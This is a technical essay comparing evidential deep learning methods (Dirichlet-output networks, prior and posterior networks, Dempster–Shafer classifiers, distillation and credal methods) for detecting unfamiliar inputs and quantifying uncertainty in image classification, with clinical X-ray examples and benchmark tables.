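One of the paper's reviewers at NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, objected that a Dirichlet distribution works just as well in an ordinary Bayesian setting, and asked why the theory of evidence was preferable. The arithmetic is the same in both. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that the network adds to a flat starting distribution. In a clinic, the network needs to add few of them for an unfamiliar film, and whether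 it does depends on training.

### The training loss

Sensoy and colleagues take the squared error between the class probabilities and the label, and average it over the Dirichlet distribution. For one picture, the average is

Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

where yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found that these produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results.

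"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" proves that the error term is always larger than the variance term, so fitting the labels takes priority over reducing the variance. It also proves that the error term falls when the correct class gains evidence or the strongest wrong class loses some.

These properties do not stop the network from producing misleading evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a network learns that a large loop is evidence for the digit zero, but some sixes have the same loop. If such sixes are rare, weakening the link between loops and zeros may raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps producing the misleading evidence.

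They therefore add a penalty that ignores the evidence for the right class and measures how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty's weight is t/10 in epoch t, or pass through the training data, until it reaches 1 in the tenth epoch and stays there. A full penalty early in training might push the evidence to zero too soon for misclassified pictures that the network could later learn.

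The formulas give these values for a picture whose right class is the first of three, with the penalty at full weight:

| Evidence | Squared error | Variance | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0, 9, 0 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 2.29 | 3.85 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3.81 | 4.49 |

The loss is lowest when the network produces evidence for the right class, and the formula sets no upper limit on that evidence. If the network cannot find the right class, producing no evidence gives a much lower loss than producing evidence for a wrong one. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any picture that the network cannot classify correctly.

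The last row shows a side effect of the penalty. Suppose a film could equally well belong to any of the three classes, and the network has trained on thousands like it. Thirty units of evidence for each class would describe that situation well, but the loss is then 4.49, compared with 0.83 for no evidence. Without the penalty, the thirty units would give the lower loss, 0.67 against 0.83. The full penalty thus trains the network to assign a large u to familiar films that are merely ambiguous, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

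### No unfamiliar pictures in training

Every term of this loss is computed from a labelled training picture, so nothing in training requires u to be large for an unfamiliar one. The network learns to produce little evidence when it cannot classify a familiar picture, and the hope is that it will do the same for unfamiliar ones. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) warn in their survey, *Prior and Posterior Networks*, that the usual training does not encourage Dirichlet networks to behave as intended.

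Evidential networks do sometimes produce nearly flat distributions for unfamiliar inputs. Ulmer and colleagues trained one on measurements of three species of iris and compared it with an ensemble of 50 networks and with Monte Carlo dropout. For a test point in an empty region about equally far from all three species, the evidential network produced an almost flat Dirichlet distribution, while the other two methods gave more probability to two of the species. But this was a single point chosen as an illustration. The data set was also small, with far fewer measurements per flower than an X-ray has pixels.

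An evidential network may still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, because it computes evidence from the same features an ordinary classifier uses to compute logits. A tuberculosis film with hazy patches may therefore produce as much evidence for pneumonia as a real pneumonia film does. Far from the training data, Hein and colleagues' argument about rays applies. Along a ray, the logits of a ReLU network eventually follow one linear formula. If any logit rises, its evidence grows without limit and u approaches 0. If all of them fall, the evidence reaches zero and u = 1.

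In the earlier example with logits 0.5x and −0.5x, u is 1 at x = 0, 0.8 at x = 1, 0.29 at x = 10 and 0.04 at x = 100. If the training data lay between −2 and 2, u would be highest in the middle of the data and lowest far outside it. A trained network need not behave this badly, but replacing softmax does not prevent this behaviour.

### The original tests

Sensoy and colleagues ran their tests on LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s. In a demonstration, they rotated a handwritten 1. The softmax version classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, both with high probability. In the evidential version, the class probabilities dropped sharply and the uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees.

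The main tests compared the evidential network with an ordinary softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. On MNIST digits, they all had test accuracies between 99.1% and 99.5%, and the evidential network's was 99.3%. The networks were also trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. On these, the evidential network reached 83%, compared with 76% for the softmax network, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. These figures count any prediction with u = 1 as an error, so they may slightly understate the evidential network's accuracy.

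Sensoy and colleagues then tested the digit networks on notMNIST, a collection of letters, and the CIFAR-10 networks on the five classes left out of their training (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). The second test is closer to the clinical problem because some of the unfamiliar classes resemble familiar ones, as cats resemble dogs and cars resemble trucks. Every possible answer was wrong, so the ideal was to spread the probability evenly across the classes. They measured how even the predicted probabilities were by their entropy, which is at most 2.30 for ten classes and 1.61 for five. They published the results as curves, without summary figures. In both tests, the evidential network's entropies were clearly closer to the maximum than those of any rival.

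The third test used adversarial images, made by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. As the shifts grew, dropout kept the highest accuracy on the digits but remained overconfident in its mistakes. The evidential network was less accurate but very uncertain when it was wrong. The test excluded the ensemble because its training had included adversarial images. The attack was designed to change the predicted class, and one that also aimed to keep the uncertainty low might have been more effective.

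These results were striking in 2018, but they leave the clinical question open. The comparisons used entropy for every method because the other methods have no ignorance mass. This made the comparison fair, but it did not test whether u itself is useful. The entropy curves also covered only unfamiliar pictures. A network that was less sure of everything would have done well on them, but in a clinic it would also refer more patients with familiar diseases. Sensoy and colleagues did show that the evidential network's accuracy on familiar pictures rose towards 100% as they rejected more predictions with high u. However, they drew no such curve for the other methods, so the paper does not show which method made the fewest confident errors at the same referral rate.

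### Prior networks

A few months earlier, *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) had proposed a network that also outputs a Dirichlet distribution but learns ignorance from examples. Its training data include unfamiliar inputs, which can be synthetic or come from another data set. The target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred near the right class for a familiar picture, and the flat distribution, with every αₖ equal to 1, for an unfamiliar one. The loss measures the divergence of the network's output from the target.

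A prior network typically sets αₖ to the exponential of the logit, so its predicted probabilities are those of softmax, and S is the softmax denominator. An ordinary classifier computes the same sum, but its loss depends only on the ratios between the exponentials, so S can take any value. The prior network's loss also depends on S, which makes the value of S meaningful.

Malinin and Gales compared the prior network with a plain network and with Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The score is the top probability, except in the last column, where it is the differential entropy of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution, which measures the distribution's spread.

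| Unfamiliar pictures | Plain network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior network | Prior network, Dirichlet spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| Everyday objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.946 |

The top probability alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the Dirichlet spread adds at most 0.004. The gain therefore probably comes from the unfamiliar training examples, which the two competing methods did not use, rather than from the explicit measure of ignorance. Hein and colleagues got a similar benefit from training on noise images with an ordinary softmax output. On familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, the prior network was no better than the plain network at detecting its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.922 against 0.924, and its error rate was slightly higher,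 at 8.5% against 8.0%.

Malinin and Gales argue that the Dirichlet spread added little because the classes in these collections rarely overlap. They created overlap by adding strong noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing, and used characters from many alphabets as the unfamiliar pictures. The plain network's entropy could no longer separate the two groups, and its AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The prior network's entropy also failed, but the spread of its Dirichlet distribution still scored 0.998. Both measures came from the same network, so extra training data cannot explain the difference between them. This is good evidence that a separate measure of ignorance can help when familiar pictures are ambiguous, at least if the network has trained on suitable unfamiliar examples.

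Suitable examples are hard to get. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue in *Posterior Network* that unfamiliar inputs are by definition unlikely to be available in advance, and that no finite sample can represent everything outside the training data. They also point out that nothing limits the parameters a prior network may produce for an input unlike any in its training, so it can be arbitrarily certain about that input. The 2018 evidential network has the same problem, because its evidence has no upper limit either.

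Their experiments support the objection. They trained prior networks on MNIST digits, using different sets of unfamiliar examples, and measured how well S separated digits from other pictures. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of familiar pictures among those accepted as the threshold loosens, on a scale to 100. A network that had trained on pictures of clothing scored 100 on clothing but 78 on handwritten Japanese characters. One that had trained on random noise scored 72 on clothing and 54 on the characters. A hospital that trained a prior network on a few known rare diseases could expect it to recognize those diseases but would have little assurance about others.

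### Posterior networks

Charpentier and colleagues wanted ignorance to follow from the training data alone, without any unfamiliar examples. In their posterior network, the first part of the network reduces each picture to a short list of features, z. A second part estimates, for each class, how densely the training pictures of that class occupy the space around z. The evidence is then

eₖ = Nₖ · p(z | k)

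where Nₖ is the number of training pictures in class k and p(z | k) is the estimated density. The steps from evidence to u stay the same. Suppose a network with three classes trained on 5,000 pneumonia films, and the other two classes have almost no density at z. If the pneumonia density is 0.01, the evidence is 50 and u is 0.06. If the density is 0.00001, the evidence is 0.05 and u is 0.98.

A probability density must integrate to one, so the total evidence over the feature space equals the number of training pictures. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. High evidence near the training pictures therefore means low evidence elsewhere. The 2018 network has no such limit and can assign high evidence everywhere.

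This works well for inputs far from the training data. The posterior network trained on digits scored a perfect 100 at separating them from pictures of clothing and Japanese characters with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The prior network that had trained on noise scored 9, because it was more certain about these pictures than about real digits.

A test with missing classes is closer to the case of a new disease. Two of the 11 classes in Sensorless Drive, a data set with 49 measurements per case, were removed and used as the unfamiliar inputs. The posterior network scored 89 using total evidence, while an ensemble scored 51 using the disagreement among its members. Without the density estimate, the posterior network's score fell to 31 and its accuracy fell from 98% to 55%, so its performance depended heavily on that estimate.

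On photographs, the posterior network's advantage over dropout depended on the size of the underlying network. With a large one, it scored 78 using total evidence and 80 using the top probability at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, while dropout scored 54 at best. With a small one, it scored 73 on both measures, the same as dropout's top probability.

The density estimate can only be as good as the features. In Li and colleagues' network, for example, dogs had much the same features as cats. A posterior network built on those features would estimate a high density for the dogs and assign them plenty of evidence. The same would probably happen with a tuberculosis film whose features match those of pneumonia.

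### Denœux's earlier classifier

The idea of basing belief on how close an input is to known cases is older than these networks. Thierry Denœux published a neural classifier based on Dempster–Shafer theory in 2000. *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning* (Tong, Xu and Denœux, 2021) describes how that classifier works and attaches it to a modern deep network.

The classifier learns a set of prototypes, which are typical points in the space of features. A prototype at distance d from the input provides support

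s = a · exp(−(ηd)²)

where a lies between 0 and 1, and η sets how fast the support fades. The prototype places a mass of s on its own class, or divides it among several classes if its membership is mixed. The remaining 1 − s goes to the full set of classes. Dempster's rule then combines the masses from all the prototypes by multiplying them, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest.

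For example, a film might get support of 0.8 from a pneumonia prototype and 0.5 from a heart failure prototype. The products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for pneumonia, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for heart failure and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the full set. The other 0.4 is contradictory because it supports both diagnoses. Dropping it and rescaling the rest gives a belief of 0.67 for pneumonia, 0.17 for heart failure and 0.17 for ignorance. If the film is far from both prototypes and gets support of only 0.01 from each, ignorance is 0.98.

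The formula therefore makes ignorance approach 1 as the features move away from every prototype, whatever the network learns. The radial-basis networks in Hein and colleagues' proof revert to equal probabilities for the same reason. But when a deep network supplies the features, distance from the prototypes indicates unfamiliarity only if unfamiliar pictures produce different features from familiar ones, so the classifier has the same weakness as the posterior network.

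The design is still in use. Denœux reports results for outlining lymphomas on combined PET and CT scans. Adding the evidential layer to a standard network raised the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 0.770 to 0.805. An ensemble of standard networks reached 0.802, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.063 against 0.050. These results are from lymphoma scans, so they are weak evidence of how the layer would respond to a different disease.

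### Ignorance mass and top probability

Liu and colleagues report results for the 2018 method that the original paper did not include. The table uses the same precision-recall measure as before, again out of 100. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is computed with the top probability as the score and the second with the ignorance mass. DUQ is a single network that scores a picture by its distance from a learned centre for each class.

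| Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | Monte Carlo dropout | DUQ | Posterior network | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Japanese characters | 94.0 | 98.5 | 95.8; 94.6 | 97.0; 96.3 |
| Digits, clothing | 96.6 | 97.9 | 97.8; 97.2 | 98.1; 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 51.4 | 80.2 | 80.2; 77.7 | 78.9; 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 45.6 | 84.8 | 82.0; 82.1 | 84.3; 84.2 |

The evidential network did better than dropout in every row and about as well as DUQ. It also slightly beat the posterior network on CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar collection closest to the training data. But Liu and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers and published models, which did not all use the same network design, so small differences between columns mean little. The table also has no column for a plain softmax network or an ensemble.

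Differences within a cell are more reliable, since both numbers describe the same method. For the evidential network, the ignorance mass never improved on the top probability by more than 0.3 points, and it was 0.7 points worse on the Japanese characters. The formulas suggest why. If all the evidence for a picture goes to one class, then

top probability = 1 − u(K − 1)/K

With evidence of 9, 0 and 0, for example, the top probability is 1 − 0.25 × 2/3, or 0.83. When all the evidence is for one class, each score determines the other, so a clinic that referred the 10% of films with the highest u would refer the same patients if it chose the 10% with the lowest top probability instead. The two rankings can differ only when some pictures have evidence for more than one class, which the training penalty discourages.

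## What the ignorance score measures

A doctor's u falls with experience. With ten possible diagnoses, a doctor who has followed 1,000 patients with a certain kind of shadow has u = 10/1,010, or about 0.01, and after a million patients it would be about 0.00001. An evidential network's u for familiar pictures does not fall like this as the training data grows. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a wide class of evidential losses pulls the network towards a fixed target, however much training data there is.

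### A target without a sample size

Most evidential losses combine a term that measures the fit to the label with a term, weighted by λ, that pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards the flat one. Shen and colleagues showed that minimizing such a loss is the same as matching a target distribution. For a picture labelled class k, the target has a parameter of 1 + ν for class k and 1 for every other class, where ν = 1/λ. The posterior network's loss, the belief matching loss and the loss of a later version of the prior network all have this form, though their inventors justified them quite differently.

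Pictures that look alike can have different labels. Suppose 70% of the films with a certain appearance show pneumonia and 30% show heart failure. The network has to give all of them the same Dirichlet distribution, so training averages the loss over both labels. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters. The average is therefore equivalent to a single loss whose target has the averaged parameters:

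α = α₀ + ν·η(x)

Here α₀ is a list of ones and η(x) is the list of true class probabilities for a picture x. With ν = 100, the target for these films is 71 for pneumonia, 31 for heart failure and 1 for every other class.

The formula does not include the number of training pictures. With ten classes and ν = 100, S is 10 + 100 = 110 and u is 10/110, or about 0.09, whether there are a thousand training pictures or a million. But u depends on λ, which an engineer chooses. The table gives the target for a picture whose label is certain. The last column is the aleatoric uncertainty, computed as the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The true aleatoric uncertainty is 0 because the label is certain.

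| λ | ν | S | Ignorance u | Top probability | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

A low u on a familiar picture therefore mostly reflects the engineer's choice of λ. The target is also the same for a disease with 20 training films as for one with 5,000. The theorem assumes that the network can fit anything and that training finds the lowest possible loss. A real network may miss the target for the rare disease, but nothing in the loss makes it err towards a higher u.

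The theorem also covers the squared error that Sensoy and colleagues used in 2018, though the target then has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues treat the penalty as applying to all the evidence, but the original penalty leaves out the evidence for the right class. With the original penalty, the loss for an unambiguous picture keeps falling as the evidence grows, so the ideal u is 0. With either penalty, the average loss over films that look the same depends only on the evidence and the class probabilities, so the best amount of evidence cannot depend on the number of films.

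To check the theorem in practice, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measured their epistemic uncertainty on held-out test data. They measured it as mutual information, using class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution in place of an ensemble's predictions. Accuracy rose with more data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant. The same happened on a toy problem with three clusters of points. In another test, the measured aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the ambiguity in the data had not changed.

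How much this matters depends on how u is used. A clinic would be wrong to read u = 0.09 as a measure of how much the network has left to learn. But if it uses u only to refer the films with the highest values, it just needs unfamiliar films to rank above familiar ones, and a constant u on familiar films would work well. The theorem covers only the kinds of picture that occur in training, so it does not determine u for unfamiliar films.

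### What a faithful score would do

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had raised similar objections in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022). They required that epistemic uncertainty fall steadily as the data grow, and that the distribution over class probabilities shrink to a single point with unlimited data. They argued that with no penalty the distribution shrinks to a point even when data are scarce, that too heavy a penalty prevents it from ever shrinking to a point, and that with too light a penalty the uncertainty does not fall steadily.

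Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of the claims about heavy and light penalties both mistakenly take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0. The correct value is minus infinity, since a uniform distribution on an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks. With the correct value, the claim about a light penalty no longer holds. The claim about a heavy penalty still holds and becomes stronger, because the fixed target keeps the distribution from shrinking to a point under any penalty.

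*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, examines whether a better loss could solve the problem. Suppose one doctor is sure that half of the patients with a certain shadow have cancer, while another thinks the share is either 20% or 80% and considers both equally likely. Both expect the next patient to have cancer with probability 0.5. A loss computed from that patient's diagnosis has the same expected value under both beliefs, so it cannot lead a network to report the second doctor's doubt. Bengs and colleagues conclude that virtually no loss of this kind has its lowest expected value when a network reports such doubt honestly. Shen and colleagues reply that the result covers only losses computed from single labels, so a network could still learn the doubt from examples that consist of whole sets of class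 probabilities.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for evidential networks. Training an ordinary network many times, each time on a fresh data set of the same size, produces a spread of predictions for one picture. This spread shows how much the answer depends on which examples happened to be in the sample. Under this standard, an evidential network's distribution should have the same spread.

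Jürgens and colleagues could build this reference only in a simulation, where they could generate unlimited data sets. Each input was a number x, and the true probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0 and 1, so half of the test range was unfamiliar. They retrained an ordinary network 100 times to get the reference, then compared the reference with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, a loss that averaged the error over the distribution, as Sensoy and colleagues' does, gave an evidential spread close to zero. Adding a penalty widened the spread, but it was still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference to the mismatch.

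They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. They also prove that for any source of data, some penalty weight and some input give the wrong spread. This leaves open whether a well-chosen weight might work. Shen and colleagues' formula suggests that such a weight could work at one sample size at most, because the reference spread narrows as the data grow and the evidential target does not.

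Both groups still see a use for the scores. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative scores, which they say probably explains why evidential networks have done well at it. Shen and colleagues also accept these networks as efficient detectors.

### The likeness to energy-based detectors

If u is useful mainly as a detector, an obvious comparison is with a detector that makes no claim to measure ignorance. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed one. Its score, called the energy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator:

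E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The energy is −4.07 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and subtracting 10 from each logit raises it to 5.93, so like u it reflects the overall level of the logits. In the version that Shen and colleagues compare with evidential networks, training pushes the energy of familiar pictures below one threshold and that of unfamiliar examples above another.

An evidential network does nearly the same thing if −log S is the energy. The target for familiar pictures is S = K + ν, or about ν when ν is large. Prior networks also train on unfamiliar pictures, for which the target is S = K. With ten classes and ν = 100, the energy thresholds would be about −4.6 and −2.3. Shen and colleagues conclude that the Dirichlet distribution is mostly a computational convenience.

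They tested this by replacing the usual loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target. This loss does not involve a Dirichlet distribution, yet the networks detected unfamiliar pictures about as well. This result supports their interpretation, although they did not directly compare the evidential methods with the energy-based detector itself.

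They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. Average detection across four kinds of unfamiliar picture improved with each smaller value. By the formula, the smallest value sets a target of u = 0.001 for every familiar picture, so the best detector was trained to give familiar pictures an ignorance score near zero. That makes sense for a detector that relies on the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but it makes the score itself even harder to interpret.

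On the toy clusters, belief matching could not distinguish the regions with training data from the empty ones. Methods that added a density estimate or unfamiliar training examples did better, but neither addition had a clear advantage on real pictures. Shen and colleagues gave a posterior network only two features so that they could plot them. The density estimate correctly gave high uncertainty to the empty areas, but the network had mapped the unfamiliar pictures to the same areas as the familiar ones.

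### Far from the training data

Far from the training data, the u of a ReLU network falls towards 0 if any logit keeps rising, and reaches 1 if all of them fall. This follows from the ray argument in Hein and colleagues' proof, though neither they nor Shen and colleagues state it as a theorem. When u falls, it is roughly K divided by the product of t and the sum of the positive slopes, where t is the distance along the ray and a slope is the rate at which a logit changes with t.

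If there are ten classes, with one logit equal to 2t and the other nine falling as t grows, a network that uses a ReLU to turn logits into evidence has an ignorance mass u of 0.5 at t = 5, 0.09 at t = 50 and 0.01 at t = 500. Some evidential networks use the exponential of the logit instead, and their u is only 0.0005 at t = 5.

When every logit falls, the evidential network has an advantage over softmax. With two logits of −t and −2t, the gap between them grows with t, so softmax confidence approaches 1 while u stays at 1. But ordinary evidential training does not control the slopes far from the data. If each logit were as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the others, all of them would fall on a quarter of rays with two classes and on about one in a thousand with ten. Real slopes are not independent, so these figures only illustrate that the advantage depends on every logit falling.

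*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) gives another argument for the same danger. Tang, Jia and colleagues argue that because the original penalty does not apply to the correct class, training can keep lowering the loss by inflating features and weights. The network then amplifies its inputs and "inevitably" assigns massive evidence even to random noise. The mechanism is plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong if all the logits can fall.

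### Two reformulations from 2026

Tang and colleagues treat the class probabilities as a hidden variable and derive the loss from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian answer. The resulting penalty covers the evidence for every class, including the right one. They also replace the last layer. Each class has a prototype r, which is a direction in the space of features, and its evidence is

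e = Softplus(γ · (cos(f, r) − m))

where f is the picture's feature vector, γ and m are learned numbers, and Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the evidence for a class cannot exceed Softplus(γ(1 − m)), however far away the input is. This prevents u from falling to zero along a ray. It does not guarantee a high u, because a distant input can still point in the direction of a prototype.

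The cosine may also discard useful information, because it depends only on the direction of the features and not on their strength. Pearce and colleagues found that most unfamiliar pictures produce weak signals in the last layer, which lowers softmax confidence. With a cosine, an image with faint signs of pneumonia can receive as much evidence as a clear case.

Tang and colleagues report that their method clearly beat earlier evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs, on both everyday and medical pictures. This does not show how the method compares with an ensemble. Shen and colleagues' theorem also still applies to the new loss, because squared error with a penalty on all the evidence is the version of the 2018 loss that the theorem covers. The evidence is now finite, but its target still does not depend on the amount of data.

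Liu and colleagues try to give u a sound meaning without changing what it measures. They interpret it as what they call distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities with the network's weights held fixed. A full Bayesian account of a prediction also includes uncertainty about the outcome given the class probabilities, and about the weights given the training data. An evidential network has a single set of weights, so it leaves out the uncertainty about them.

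They support this by showing that when S is large, the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution is approximately

(K − 1) / (2S)

which shrinks in proportion to 1/S, as u does. They accept that u does not go to zero with unlimited data. Under their interpretation this is not a contradiction, since u was never meant to include the uncertainty about the weights. But the part they leave out is the part that more data would reduce, and it is what many readers would expect an ignorance score to show.

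Liu and colleagues describe their method's results on unfamiliar inputs as comparable to those of earlier evidential methods. The method's benefit is mainly conceptual, such as showing that the K in u = K/S is a choice. Other researchers had already replaced K with an adjustable number and reported better results, and Jøsang and colleagues suggested 2. With ten classes and total evidence of 100, using 2 instead of K lowers u from 0.09 to 0.02. Tang and colleagues prove that one unit per class minimizes their bound on the network's error. This does not conflict with the suggestion of 2, because the proof assumes at least one unit per class, and a total of 2 spread over ten classes gives each only 0.2.

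### Learning from many networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to leaving out uncertainty about the network's weights. They propose measuring this uncertainty with many networks, then training a single evidential network to reproduce it.

They drew 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training pictures, and trained an ordinary classifier on each. This gave 100 sets of class probabilities for every training picture. They then trained one network to output a Dirichlet distribution under which those 100 sets were as likely as possible, a kind of copying called distillation. The network learns from whole sets of probabilities instead of single labels, so the doctors' problem no longer arises. The more the 100 classifiers disagree, the wider the distribution. In the test with growing training sets, the network's uncertainty fell steadily, as epistemic uncertainty should.

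The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score. The distorted pictures are CIFAR-10 test images with blur, shuffled pixels or altered contrast.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Everyday objects | Distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network (2018) | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
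| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Later prior network | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Distilled subsets | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

The new method had the highest AUROC on clothing and everyday objects, but belief matching was slightly better on the other two collections. The gain was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble averaged 0.757 over the four kinds of unfamiliar picture, against 0.669 for the 2018 network. But the result depends on which networks are copied, since a network that copied dropout's varied predictions averaged only 0.588.

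The prior network did surprisingly badly for a method that trains on unfamiliar pictures. Shen and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's signals using the statistics of each batch. The prior network improved when they removed batch normalization. This sensitivity may explain why published results for prior networks disagree so much.

The methods differed less at detecting errors on familiar pictures. On CIFAR-100, using the top probability to separate right predictions from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.857 for the new method and 0.849 for the 2018 network. A variant called Fisher-EDL scored higher, at 0.861, but classified only 55.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 65.4% for the new method. A clinic would probably prefer the new method to Fisher-EDL because it makes fewer errors.

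All the competing methods in these tests were evidential. The tests did not include an ordinary softmax network or a plain ensemble, so they do not show whether copying 100 networks is better than using ten directly. The new method takes little compute to run but a lot to train, and it did better with more networks to copy. It also reproduces any confident error that all of them share.

### Results on ImageNet

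Hofman and colleagues did include the simpler methods in their 2026 benchmark. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and averaged three runs for each method. One near collection contains other ImageNet classes that are easily confused with the trained ones, and the other contains photographs that people checked one by one for trained classes. The far collections contain pictures of plants and animals and pictures of textures.

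The table lists some of the methods. The last column gives the average accuracy on the familiar pictures the network has not rejected, as it rejects more and more of them.

| Method | Near inputs, AUROC | Far inputs, AUROC | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 |
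| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.927 |
| Evidential network (2018) | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 |

The posterior network was barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar pictures. The 2018 method scored higher than some methods, such as an ensemble that shares all but its last layer, which scored 0.681 on near inputs and 0.733 on far ones. But it had no advantage in any column that would justify replacing softmax.

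Some of this weakness may come from the scale of the task. The posterior network has to estimate a separate density for each of 1,000 classes in a space of 16 features, which is much harder than its original test problems. The 2018 method also needed a final penalty weight of 0.01 instead of 1. On CIFAR-10, a task closer to the original ones, it nearly matched the ordinary network, with AUROCs of 0.861 against 0.872 on near inputs and 0.890 against 0.912 on far ones. The ensemble scored 0.901 and 0.928.

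The natural posterior network, a successor that estimates one density for all classes together, did far worse than guessing on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220. Its ignorance score was higher for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues had found the same reversal using mutual information, with AUROCs between 0.149 and 0.263. Two groups got this result separately, so a mistake in one group's code is unlikely to explain it.

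Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, where epistemic uncertainty should matter directly because the program repeatedly requests labels for the pictures it is most uncertain about and then retrains. The CIFAR-10 test started with 1,000 labelled pictures and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The 2018 method had an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen pictures and 84.3% for the ensemble. These figures do not isolate the quality of u, because the evidential network may learn poorly from few labels. On a set of handwritten letters, it averaged 17.7%, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary network with random choices.

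Credal methods, which represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, were the best detectors on both near and far inputs. The credal wrapper starts from an ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, and its credal set contains every distribution within these limits. The limits work much like belief and plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory. The wrapper measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

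For example, if three networks all give a 0.5 probability of cancer, the set contains one distribution and the epistemic uncertainty is 0, however ambiguous the film is. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the entropy ranges from 0.325 to 0.693, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368.

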